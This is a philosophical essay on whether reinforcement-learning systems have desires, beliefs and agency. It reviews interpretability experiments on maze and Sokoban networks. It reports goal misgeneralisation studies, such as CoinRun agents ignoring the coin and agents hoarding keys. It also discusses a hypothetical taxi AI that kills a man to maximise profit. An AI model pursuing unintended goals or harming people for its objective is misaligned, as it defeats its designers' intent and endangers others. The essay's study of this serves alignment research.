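Räz (2016) proposes in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency* that a system need only own the mechanism that produces its behaviour to have a thin kind of agency, and that it comes to own this mechanism by learning. The example is a simple program that defends a line against an attacker. Before moving left or right, the attacker shows an arrow, and the defender blocks the attack by moving the same way as the attacker. At first the defender is equally likely to move either way, whichever arrow appears. Each successful block strengthens the link between that arrow and that move, until the defender blocks most attacks.

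Räz compares this learner with two other programs. One has the correct moves wired in and never fails, but its designers settled everything it does. The other always moves at random, blocks half the attacks and has no mechanism of its own. Räz concludes that the learner's links are up to the learner, because they are neither its designers' choice nor an accident. If the arrows change their meaning after 250 rounds, the wired program would be wrong every time from then on, while the learner can recover. Versions of the learner that forget faster recover sooner, but never become quite as reliable.

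Ruling out designers and chance doesn't show that a mechanism is the learner's own. A river's course is neither designed nor random, but it isn't up to the river. Räz can answer that the learner, unlike the river, keeps the links that brought success. But the designers decided what would count as success. The defender learned how to block attacks but had no part in making blocking its goal. Räz admits that designers still set the learning rule and the program's basic structure, and says that the program represents no reasons or intentions. Owning a mechanism in this sense may be enough for the minimal agency that Butlin describes. But the standard theory's fifth condition concerns who owns the beliefs and desires, and Räz's defender may not have any.

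Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, develop a related distinction drawn from Ryle. Glass does nothing to become fragile, whereas a pianist learns to play by practising and gets rusty without practice. They call fragility an object-centred disposition and the pianist's skill an agent-centred ability. A chess program that follows fixed rules will go on losing to a strategy that beats it, so it has only object-centred dispositions. Reinforcement learners improve through feedback, so Kasirzadeh and McGeer credit them with agent-centred abilities. They call these abilities "blended" because they differ from ours. A trained network doesn't get rusty, engineers can copy its skills in one go, and it may fail after a small change in conditions that wouldn't trouble a person.

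Kasirzadeh and McGeer define practice as something agents do intentionally, in which they try out an approximation of the ability and adjust it in response to feedback. If practice has to be intentional, saying that the two-route learner practises assumes that it already acts intentionally. If trial and error is enough, the learner does practise, but this is a fact about its history and doesn't show that it has desires. Kasirzadeh and McGeer leave open whether future learners could respond to reasons as reasons. A game player may adopt a better strategy because it earns more reward, without understanding why the strategy is better.

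### Responsibility for ends one cannot change

In a 2026 talk, *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada argued that the source of a learner's ends does matter for blame. A learner whose reward function, the rule that assigns its rewards, gives it 10 for cheese and nothing for grapes may choose grapes by mistake, or because it doesn't know where the cheese is. But if its value estimates are accurate and it makes no errors, it will choose cheese. It can't learn to aim at grapes, because reward is the standard for whether its learning succeeds. If the reward function instead favours harmful outcomes over good ones, the learner can't knowingly and competently do good, so Sripada concludes that it isn't morally responsible for the harm.

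Sripada considers several ways around the fixed reward function. Giving the learner a larger task would leave its reward function unchanged, and adding randomness would only make the learner less predictable. Engineers could add a higher-level reward function that selects among lower ones, but the higher one would itself be fixed. They could also reward the learner for doing whatever morality requires, which would let it reason its way to new moral principles. But they could just as easily have rewarded it for doing whatever its selfish interests require, and then no moral principle it discovered would motivate it.

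Another suggestion is that learners with different reward functions might converge on the right aims, just as people who start with different degrees of confidence in a claim tend to converge as they get more evidence. Sripada answers that initial beliefs correspond to a learner's value estimates, which do change with experience. The reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy by which we judge beliefs, and evidence doesn't change that standard.

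None of this supports the claim that a learner's ends are really its designers'. In the argument, the learners act knowingly and competently, and the reward function fixes what they seek for its own sake. If a learner had no ends of its own, it would have none to be stuck with. Likewise, a person can have a desire without being to blame for having it.

Sripada finds it plausible that people are reinforcement learners too, but calls this an open empirical question. On Sripada's account, a boy comes to want the Detroit Lions to win because he innately enjoys his father's company and watching athletic feats. These likings attach him to the team, and its wins then become rewarding in themselves. His desire therefore comes from his biology and his family. If people do work like this, the argument about responsibility applies to them as well as to machines. But the grown man still wants the Lions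 to win, and that desire may be why he buys a ticket.

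## Which internal state would be the desire

If the Lions fan buys a ticket because he wants his team to win, then some internal state of his is that desire. In a reward-trained system, the candidates for the desire are the reward signal, the learned value estimates, and a representation, somewhere in the trained policy, of an outcome that the system works towards.

To tell these apart, suppose engineers train three learners on the two-route task. The Q-learner stores its estimate of 9 for Right, and the planner stores its record that Right leads to B, where Up earns 10. The third learner is an actor-critic, which stores its policy in the actor. The critic's estimates train the actor but play no part in choosing an output. The engineers freeze all three learners, return them to A, and make one change at a time.

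| Change after freezing | Q-learner | Actor-critic learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop giving any reward | Right | Right | Right |
| Set the estimate of what Right will bring to 0 | Left | Right | Stores no such estimate |
| Set the recorded payoff for Up to 0 | Has no such record | Has no such record | Left |

Cutting off the reward changes none of the choices, so current reward doesn't cause them. The Q-learner's choice depends on a value estimate, and the planner's depends on a record of an outcome. The actor-critic learner goes Right whatever its critic's estimates are, because its actor stores only a tendency to go Right.

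Psychologists face a similar question about brains. Some doubt that brains store values for actions, and prefer to model behaviour with policy-gradient learners, which adjust a policy directly. Fox and Loewenstein (2025) reply in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* that these learners still need values for learning, though not for acting. This difference matters on a causal theory of action, because a desire has to cause the behaviour and not just the earlier learning.

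Engineers often describe reward as the system's goal. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that all we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives axioms for when this holds, and treats the agent's own desires separately from its designer's goals. Even if a designer can express a goal perfectly as a reward, a system trained on that reward may not want the same thing.

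### The taxi that wants profit

In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) imagine a self-driving taxi called Tesber whose main goal is to maximise profit. Tesber has learned that obeying traffic rules usually helps, but that breaking them can be quicker when nobody is watching. One night it detects a man lying in a narrow lane. It infers that the most efficient option is to run him over, and does so. A human driver who did this for the same reason would be ruthless, and Altehenger and colleagues argue that we can fittingly disapprove of Tesber too, whether or not anyone deserves punishment.

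Their argument requires that Tesber can have intrinsic desires, meaning that it can want something for its own sake. They consider four theories of what a desire is.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory is that a desire is a disposition to act. Nora wants tea if she is disposed to get herself some, whether or not she has pleasant thoughts about it. In a simple version, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Tesber is disposed to do whatever it represents as an efficient way to make money, and this disposition doesn't depend on a more basic one, so on this theory Tesber has an intrinsic desire for profit.

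Someone might object that Tesber's representations aren't beliefs, perhaps because beliefs must help to produce speech. Altehenger and colleagues answer that this requirement would exclude infants, most animals and people with severe aphasia, and that any account loose enough to include them will also include Tesber or a closely related system. The second claim needs more support, because many animals meet Starzak and Newen's conditions, but Tesber would meet them only if it could also use its information about the man in the lane for other purposes.

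The simple version fits the two-route planner, which does whatever its model predicts will earn the most points, but not the Q-learner, which makes no such predictions. Davidson also worried that a bare disposition, like solubility, explains little. Altehenger and colleagues allow for this by saying the desire may be the state that grounds the disposition. In the planner, that state would be the record that Up earns 10, together with the rule of taking the highest total.

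On the second theory, which Ruth Millikan and David Papineau defend in different versions, a desire for something is a state whose proper function is to cause behaviour that brings it about. Functions can come from evolution or from learning, as in Dretske's and Butlin's accounts, and Altehenger and colleagues add that they can come from a designer's intentions. On that view, a planner with typed-in payoffs could have desires, although Butlin denies that it is an agent. A state can also keep its function after losing its effect. If someone disconnected Tesber's motors, Tesber would no longer be disposed to drive anywhere, but the state that used to send it to customers would still have the function of doing so.

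The third is the reward theory, which Timothy Schroeder proposed in 2004 and developed with Nomy Arpaly in 2014. Altehenger and colleagues illustrate it with Louis, who is learning to dance with Ella. She moves her left foot forward, he moves his right foot back, and she smiles. Seeing the smile makes his brain more likely to release a learning signal, which strengthens the connection between her step and his. According to the reward theory, Louis's intrinsic desire that people smile at him is this arrangement, in which representing a smile makes the learning signal more likely.

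Schroeder's argument links two senses of "reward", according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Three Faces of Desire*. Ordinarily, to reward people is to give them something they desire. If reinforcement learning theory studies this same kind of reward, it can reveal what desire is, much as chemistry revealed what water is. The reward theory can also accommodate desires that nobody can act on, such as a fan's wish that his team had won yesterday, which are hard to explain if desires are dispositions to act.

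Schroeder's theory covers only intrinsic desires. Haas proposes instead that to desire something is to assign it either reward or expected value, not necessarily consciously. On this view, the Q-learner's 9 could be an instrumental desire to go Right, like a coffee drinker's desire to grind the beans. Haas also suggests that philosophers might eventually replace the notion of desire with the technical notions of reward and expected value. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that identifying what people value with representations of either kind would leave something out.

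The last theory, which Galen Strawson defended in 1994, identifies a desire with a disposition to have certain feelings, such as being pleased on learning that one's team has won. This theory leaves open whether Tesber has desires. It seems to imply that Tesber has none, but Altehenger and colleagues point out that nobody knows which physical or functional properties feelings depend on, so a machine might have them. They think the first three theories imply that Tesber does have desires.

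If Tesber does want profit, that desire and its prediction about the quickest route rationalise running the man over. But Altehenger and colleagues blame it for lacking an intrinsic desire to avoid killing people. They hold that an absence can explain an event if the missing thing could easily have been present and would have made a difference. For example, crops can fail because it didn't rain, but not because aliens didn't make every plant immortal. Tesber's designers could easily have given it a desire not to kill, and it would then have stopped.

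### Rewards that come from outside

This argument is weakest where it uses the reward theory, and that step is important because the argument's account of blame comes from Arpaly and Schroeder. Altehenger and colleagues say that many current learning algorithms are mechanisms of the required kind, and give the example of a game character that learns from a human player's feedback. But the reward theory requires the system's own representation of an outcome to make a learning signal more likely, as when Louis sees the smile and his brain produces the signal. In the game, the player judges that things went well. In the two-route task, a separate program sends the 10, and the learner need not have represented anything good beforehand.

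Altehenger and colleagues avoid this problem by imagining that Tesber's representation of profit produces the learning signal. Engineers could build such a taxi, for example with a network that reads the taxi's accounts and generates the reward. But we can't conclude that a system is built this way just because it learned from reward.

Animals can't get their rewards the way the two-route learner does. As Haas notes, nobody hands an animal points, so its brain must somehow turn the taste of an apple into a reward. A machine would be more like an animal if we counted the program that computes its reward as part of the system. That system would satisfy the reward theory during training, but the desire would belong to the network and the program together, and engineers usually deploy the network without the program.

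The reward theory also implies that if engineers switched off Tesber's learning, it would immediately lose its desire for profit, because none of its representations could still produce a learning signal. But it would go on driving exactly as before. A person who suddenly lost the ability to learn from rewards would presumably still want things such as food.

Schroeder could answer that human reward signals do more than drive learning. Haas quotes him as saying that strong desires have powerful effects on behaviour because they generate powerful reward signals, which act on a part of the brain that controls movement. He and Arpaly also attribute the effects of desires on feeling and thought to the reward system. If so, damage to that system might well remove a person's desire for breakfast. But this answer makes the theory less plausible for the Q-learner. States of the human reward system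 could be desires because they affect learning, movement, feeling and thought, whereas the Q-learner's reward affects its behaviour only through learning, by changing stored numbers.

### Turner on what reward does

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward-trained systems do not, in general, come to seek reward. Suppose a robot gets a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward changes its network so that the processing that led to the rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. That processing was probably about rubbish, bins and how to grip things. If none of it was about reward, there was no reward-seeking tendency for training to strengthen.

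Turner argued that training favours anything that reliably goes with reward as strongly as it favours aiming at reward itself. This was a response to the objection that training favours whichever policy earns the most reward, so it should favour one that aims at reward. If a learner earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also favours reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution favoured people who left many descendants, but most people care more about food, friends and love than about how many descendants they have.

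Turner's argument shows that reward needn't become the goal, but doesn't rule it out. What a system learns to seek depends on what it already represents when the reward arrives. Turner later conceded that a language model, which is trained on text about reward before its reinforcement learning begins, could learn to seek reward more easily than assumed in the 2022 argument.

Turner also suggested telling the difference by testing whether a system prefers reward without the completed task or the completed task without reward. The two nearly always occur together during ordinary training, so the most useful experiments separate what earned the reward from what used to accompany it.

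### The coin and the wall

The best-known experiments of this kind are in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). They used CoinRun, a video game in which a figure starts at the left of each level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put it in random places, the trained system still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues something other than what its reward was for.

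Goal misgeneralisation became much rarer when the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels. They also trained systems to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and the systems kept heading for that corner after the cheese had moved. In another game, the system was rewarded only for opening chests, each of which used up one key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the system collected all of them before opening the last chests, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it also tried to collect the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed how many it held. It behaved as if it had first wanted keys for opening chests and then come to want them for their own sake.

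The CoinRun system was an actor-critic learner, so Langosco and colleagues could compare the actor, which chose its moves, with the critic, which estimated value. They showed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin used to be, but the actor kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it got there. The value estimates and the policy therefore favoured different things, neither of which was the coin.

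The theories of desire disagree about this system. If a desire is a disposition to act, the system wants to go right, provided it has something like a belief about how to get there. If a desire depends on proper function, the answer is unclear, because training preserved the tendency to move right, which led to both the end of the level and the coin. On the reward theory, if we count the game's reward program as part of the system, it wants the coin, since only the coin produced a learning signal. But a desire for the coin does not explain where the system went. A defender could reply that people also walk past things they want without recognising them, but this system ran past the coin in level after level.

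Langosco and colleagues' results are good evidence against treating the reward as what the system wants, but weaker evidence that it wants something else. A simple tendency to press "right" whenever the way is clear could produce similar behaviour in CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) say that their definition of a goal doesn't require a system to represent the goal internally or desire to pursue it. Researchers have since located goal representations in some networks by altering the networks' activity, but behaviour alone can't establish that such representations exist.

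One of Shah and colleagues' examples bears more directly on reward. They took a system that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert partner, and replaced the expert with a partner that always went in a wrong order. The system received its past reward as an input, so it had the information that it was losing points. It followed the bad partner anyway, and its score kept falling. If it had been seeking reward competently, it should have stopped following and tried other orders.

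Later researchers found ways to change what such systems pursue. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard system on 100,000 levels of the game *CoinRun* and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, barely better than the 55.50% achieved by a program that only moved right. They then used images from the new levels, without any rewards, to generate two hypotheses about what the original reward had been for: reaching the coin or reaching the right-hand end. A person chose the first, and after retraining on it, the system got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

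*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports another way to reduce goal misgeneralisation, through the choice of training levels. Ordinary training maximises average reward, so a policy can do well while failing in rare levels. The paper's method instead minimises the worst expected shortfall from the best possible score. The paper shows that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the worst shortfall. In its experiments, current methods for minimising this shortfall were more robust, though they didn't always find the ideal policy.

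Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether reward-trained systems have stable preferences outside training. They trained 108 networks to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, some with one goal and some with two in succession. They then put each network in mazes containing two objects, testing each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects 100 times. Training had not specified which of two unfamiliar objects a network should choose.

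If a network's choices are coherent, a single score for each object should predict which of two objects the network will usually go to. Brown and Young fitted scores to three quarters of the pairs, and these correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Networks trained on one goal and then another also continued to favour features of the first, even when the second lacked them. A network's preferences therefore depend on its whole history of reward, not only on what was rewarded most recently. These results support the view that the networks have stable dispositions, which on the first theory is most of what it takes to have desires. But the scores summarise each network's choices, and Brown and Young didn't show that a corresponding state inside the network causes those choices.

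### Reward as a standard and as evidence

*Two notions of a goal*, a reply to Turner, accepts that systems don't usually learn to pursue reward as such, but denies that reward merely pushes them into new habits. It distinguishes target states, the outcomes a system's behaviour aims at, from a success metric, the quantity a learner uses to judge how valuable outcomes are. Eating ice cream might be a target state, and the value the resulting reward signal conveys would be the success metric.

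One argument for this view is that a system that never stops learning must weigh the best known outcome against the chance of discovering a better one, and that it needs a common scale to compare them. This seems right for a system that does weigh them, but the two-route learner explores at random and so doesn't make the comparison. A system frozen after training has only its target states, and only these could cause what it does.

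In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) explains the difficulty as a conflict between two demands. Reward should be a simple signal that an animal's brain can generate from birth, and it should also be what the animal ultimately tries to get. If reward is only the signal, love and science are just means of triggering it, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that does so. If reward is the achievement of sophisticated goals, such as proving a famous conjecture, we need to explain how people acquired those goals, since learning them seems to require some earlier standard of success.

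De Font-Reaulx's solution is to treat reward signals as evidence of what he calls basic value. A signal from the retina helps us estimate how far away a tree is, but our estimate is about the tree, not the signal. Similarly, a reward signal updates our representation of how valuable something is without being what we value. Someone who knows that a drug caused a reward signal can discount the signal, as we discount an optical illusion.

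The two-route planner can illustrate this if it treats the payoff for Up as uncertain. Suppose it starts with a 10% chance that Up is really worth 10 and a 90% chance that it is worth nothing. Its sensor reads 10 nine times in ten if Up is valuable and one time in ten if it isn't. After one reading of 10, the probability that Up is valuable is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

so the planner expects Up to be worth 5. Going Right is then worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and it goes Right. Now suppose it learns that someone had jammed the sensor at 10. The reading tells it nothing, so the probability goes back to 10% and the expected worth of Up to 1. Right is now worth 0.9, which is less than the 1 it would get from Left, so it goes Left. An ordinary Q-learner couldn't do this, because it has no way of representing that a reward was misleading.

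De Font-Reaulx holds that basic value need not exist outside the mind. He imagines Kurt, who optimises for holiness and whose behaviour we can explain even if nothing is holy. But he also says that every motivational state aims to track expected basic value. Larry's desire is still better read as the value his mind assigns to having a haircut, since it would be odd to conclude that he wants basic value and not a haircut. This would make value representations the best candidates for desires, so long as they concern outcomes and help to cause what he does. The planner's 5 for Up comes closer to this than the Q-learner's 9, which does not represent an outcome.

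### Representing something as good

A similar question arises about pleasure. *AI Wellbeing* notes that Schroeder took pleasure to be the representation of an increase in how well one's desires are satisfied, and argues that language agents could have pleasure if they represented such increases. This account explains pleasure in terms of desire, so anyone who accepts it can't also use pleasure to explain what desires are without circularity.

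In his 2026 talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin asked what a state must do to evaluate something as good or bad. He proposed that it must pick out an ongoing or imagined action, state or stimulus, and motivate behaviour that amounts to taking a positive or negative attitude towards it. For example, pain in a bruise makes you stop touching it, whereas a conditioned left turn at a junction expresses no attitude towards the junction. He more tentatively suggested that the state should feed into further processing rather than directly cause an action. A valenced experience must also be conscious, but the other conditions apply whether or not the system is conscious.

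These conditions exclude some obvious candidates, such as the reward. When a typical network is trained, the reward arrives only after the network has processed an input and produced an output. The reward can then change the network's connections, but it can't affect how the network processed that input, so it gives the network no evaluation of the input during processing. Butlin notes an exception for networks that receive earlier rewards as inputs and can connect them with what they did.

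He was more favourable to the value network in AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at Go. The network evaluates possible future positions during play, and its evaluations make the moves that lead to them more or less likely, without any reward or learning. The action values of DQN, the Atari player, seemed to him more like feelings of motivation, because they come at the end of the evaluation instead of feeding into it. By the same reasoning, the Q-learner's 9 for Right is closer to an urge to go Right than to an evaluation. The planner's 10 for Up is a better candidate, because it contributes to a comparison before the planner chooses.

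### Preferences written into the system

Some systems have a component their designers call preferences. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, argue that active inference systems, which come from theoretical neuroscience, fit Davidson's model of action particularly well. An active inference system has no reward function. It keeps probabilities for how the world is, which serve as its beliefs, and a separate set of probabilities that favour certain observations, which serve as its desires. It chooses the course of action with the lowest expected free energy, which is, roughly, a score that is low when the system expects to get its preferred observations and to learn something useful.

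One example is a T-shaped maze with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other. If the system's preferences give cheese a probability of 0.9 and shock 0.1, the natural logarithms of these numbers differ by about 2.2. Once the system knows which arm holds the cheese, it chooses as a planner would if cheese earned 2.2 points more than a shock. If it doesn't know, it may first go to a cue that reveals where the cheese is, because the information is worth the detour.

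A probability of 0.9 for cheese works as a desire, although it looks like a prediction. When the system expects a shock instead, it changes its actions and keeps the preference, whereas it would revise a mistaken belief. Wilson and colleagues are right that this design separates belief from desire more clearly than a Q-learner does. But the two-route planner also stores its map separately from its payoffs, so theirs is an argument for planners in general over model-free learners. The system's preferences are also for observations, so a convincing image of cheese would satisfy them just as well as real cheese.

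*Desire homuncularism*, which develops a late idea of Dennett's, proposes that real caring consists of complex desires built from simpler ones, not a goal stored in one place. It likens real caring to a volunteer club rather than a company. A company still aims at profit after replacing an employee, and someone could satisfy that aim on paper by falsifying a spreadsheet. A club's goals are made up of what its members want, so they shift a little when one member replaces another, and deceiving the club would mean deceiving each member. On this view, AlphaGo would not care whether it won, because its parts want nothing.

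This fits the intuition that AlphaGo doesn't care, but that intuition is the main thing in dispute. An agent can have a desire even if it is easily deceived about whether the desire has been satisfied. A man who buys a forged Vermeer still wanted a real one. The standard theory requires a desire to help cause the behaviour, but doesn't require it to be made of smaller desires. The club does suggest, though, that a system's goal might be spread across many parts. Engineers can change what the planner pursues by editing one number, but a large trained network may have no such number.

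## Experiments on whether internal states steer trained networks

Nobody writes a goal into a large trained network by hand, so researchers who want to know whether it has one must search its millions of learned numbers. On the standard theory, anything they find must both resemble a goal and help cause what the system does.

Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, separates the question of whether a behaviour is an action from the question of whether the system can act at all. Philosophers rarely ask the second question about healthy adults, but with machines we have to settle it first. According to Wong, researchers can study a system's mechanism, as a physiologist would, or watch its behaviour, as a field biologist would with a new species. Researchers who study mechanisms may assume that every agent must be built like the agents they already know. Watching behaviour can lead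 them to attribute agency too readily, since people see it even in moving geometric shapes.

Wong therefore recommends combining the two approaches, and thinks we would stop calling something an agent if we found no plausible mechanism behind its behaviour. Dennett might keep calling it an agent as long as his predictions came true. But anyone who thinks actions have mental causes should agree with Wong.

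### Reading a state and changing it

When a network processes an input, each of its units takes on a value called an activation. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from these activations. For example, they might run a network through thousands of mazes, record its activations, and train a probe to predict the exit's location from them. If the probe succeeds in new mazes, the activations carry information about where the exit is.

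The network may still not use that information. For example, the critic's estimates in the actor-critic learner carry accurate information about future reward but play no part in its choices. A probe might also compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. Researchers guard against this by keeping probes small and comparing them with probes given only the network's input.

To find out whether a network uses a state, researchers change the activations while the network is running and see what it does. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) adds that an edit should be selective, changing the intended information without corrupting the rest. If a state represents the exit as being on the left, editing it to represent the exit as being on the right should make the network go right. An edit that only makes the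 network move erratically shows very little. Peacocke and Bishop proposed much the same test for people, so a successful edit is evidence that a state causes behaviour and also some evidence that it does so in the right way.

### A maze network with a movable target

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always in the top right 5×5 block of the maze. In new mazes, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right corner.

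They first examined its behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner divided at a fork. Using three distances, they correctly predicted whether the network would reach the cheese in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which helped predict the outcome even after accounting for the number of steps. But only the number of steps affects how soon the network can reach the cheese, so a desire to get there quickly, together with accurate beliefs about the walls, would not make sense of this pattern.

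About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations that works like a rough map of the maze. In 11 of them, the activations were high where the cheese was. To see whether the network used these channels, Mini and colleagues replaced their activations with ones recorded in a different maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly by carrying information about where the cheese is, though they seem to carry some other information too.

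The researchers then set one activation out of 32,768 to a high value at a place they chose, and the network often went to the corresponding part of the maze. They scored each attempt by the geometric mean of the probabilities the network gave to the moves along the path. For example, a path of three moves with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 would score the cube root of 0.27, or about 0.65. In 13×13 mazes without cheese, the average score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese at the target worked even better, so the network must also track cheese in ways they hadn't found.

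Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, but the channels may only register where the cheese is in the input. Similarly, if someone persuades Larry that Gus has moved his shop across the road, Larry crosses over because his belief about the shop has changed, while his desire for a haircut stays the same.

Another of their experiments supports this reading. They calculated how the presence of cheese changed the network's activations and subtracted that difference. The network then usually behaved as if there were no cheese. This alone could mean either that it no longer detected the cheese or that it no longer wanted it. But when they used the same subtraction in other mazes, it seemed to work only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Removing a desire for cheese should have worked wherever the cheese was.

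The maze experiments are therefore good evidence that a belief-like state causes behaviour, and does so partly because of its content, since editing different places on the map sends the network to different places in the maze. They are weaker evidence of a desire. A better candidate for a desire is a pattern of activity that made the network more likely to go to the top right corner when it was added. This pattern may reflect how much priority the network gives to the corner. But if it measured the strength of a desire, subtracting it should have made the network less likely to go there, and it didn't.

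### A Sokoban player that forms plans

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into the wrong corner makes the level impossible. The network played on an 8×8 grid with four boxes, and its designers gave it no model of the game. Before each move, it passes its view of the board through three layers three times, and it carries its activity over to the next move. Networks of this type solve more levels when given extra time before their first move, which suggests planning, but Bush and colleagues wanted evidence from inside the network.

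They count a system as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They first trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". The simplest probes used only the 32 activations for that square in one layer, yet they did far better than probes given only the board.

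Together, these predictions form a map of arrows, which usually join into routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one level, the network began with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, the map predicted the player's later actions more accurately. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it comes mainly from examples like the blocked route.

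For the interventions, the researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 more with a short and a long route for a box. Without intervention, the network chose the short route. The researchers added the activity pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

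Edits to the player's route succeeded in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% for random patterns of similar size. Edits to a box's route succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns. The researchers had marked only the first step of the long route, so the network had to supply the rest.

The edited states represent what the player will do, so they resemble intentions more than beliefs or desires. The experiment is strong evidence that such states cause behaviour, and some evidence that they do so in the right way. The states also partly meet the requirement that mental states rationalise behaviour, since a push away from a target can make sense as a step in a longer planned route. But the push makes sense only if the player wants boxes on targets, and editing these states did not reveal a separate state with that content.

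Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test on a similar network in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They used difficult levels from a standard collection instead of specially built ones, and measured how often an edit changed a move as intended. The table gives each probe's accuracy as an F1 score, which is high when the probe detects most of the true cases and raises few false alarms.

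| What the probe predicted | F1 score, out of 100 | Edits that worked, on average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which way a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Which way the player will move | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best-case measure counts an edit as successful if the researchers could produce at least one alternative move that didn't obviously trap a box. The probe for the next box was fairly accurate, but editing the state it read rarely changed the next move. A state that is easy to read may therefore have little effect on behaviour.

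These results look much worse than those of Bush and colleagues, but their specially built levels always offered a second workable route, which difficult levels often lack. The network also tended to resist edits that would have trapped a box, as one would expect if it were pursuing the goal of getting boxes onto targets. But Taufeeque and colleagues suggest instead that these edits failed because they changed only one square, while the rest of the network still held the old plan. When they stopped editing, the network usually went back to a better plan. Its plans guide what it does, as Bratman's intentions do, but it is not clear that they resist reconsideration as he requires.

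The network also tended to walk in circles before touching a box, although it lost 0.1 points for every step. Its plans improved faster during these circles than at comparable times, and making it wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. Circling therefore seems to give the network time to plan, which would make it reasonable. But this doesn't show that the network circles for that reason, since training may simply have reinforced walking about whenever a plan was incomplete.

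### Local rules

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how this network builds its plans. In 59 of its 96 channels, a high activation at a square means the player or a box will leave that square in a particular direction. When the researchers erased what these channels had stored from the previous step, the proportion of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing a random 37 of the 59 reduced it by 41.3%.

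The connections between channels extend a route by a square or so at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which can spread back along a route and erase it. If two routes for a box compete at the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Cutting the connections responsible for this suppression left both routes active.

The network's use of local rules, such as "if there's an arrow here, put another one in the next square", doesn't show that it lacks plans, because the two-route planner's search also consists of small steps, such as multiplying 10 by 0.9. More importantly, the network's rules combine information from different parts of the board, so an obstacle near a target can change which way the player first pushes a distant box. The rules also work outside the situations that the network trained on. It trained only on 10×10 boards, but it solved a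 40×40 level after the researchers multiplied the strength of the connections that extend routes by 1.4, so it probably didn't just memorise responses to particular boards.

The objection is stronger for beliefs and desires. Some of the network's information about how a push moves a box is built into its fixed connections, so the network can't revise it during a game as a believer might. The network also doesn't seem to store a preference for short routes. It loses points for each step, but the activations along a route don't reflect the route's length. It usually takes the shorter route because that route connects a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two routes.

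In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a representation of how good each whole plan was and failed to find one. They later described the network's activations as similar to a value function, because targets strengthen a route and obstacles weaken it, and concluded that the network pursues a learned goal by internal planning. The network's connections start routes at the targets, and this seems to be what makes the targets its ends. That may be enough for a desire if a desire is whatever grounds a disposition to act, but not if it must be a separate state that could combine with different information.

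### Replications and follow-ups

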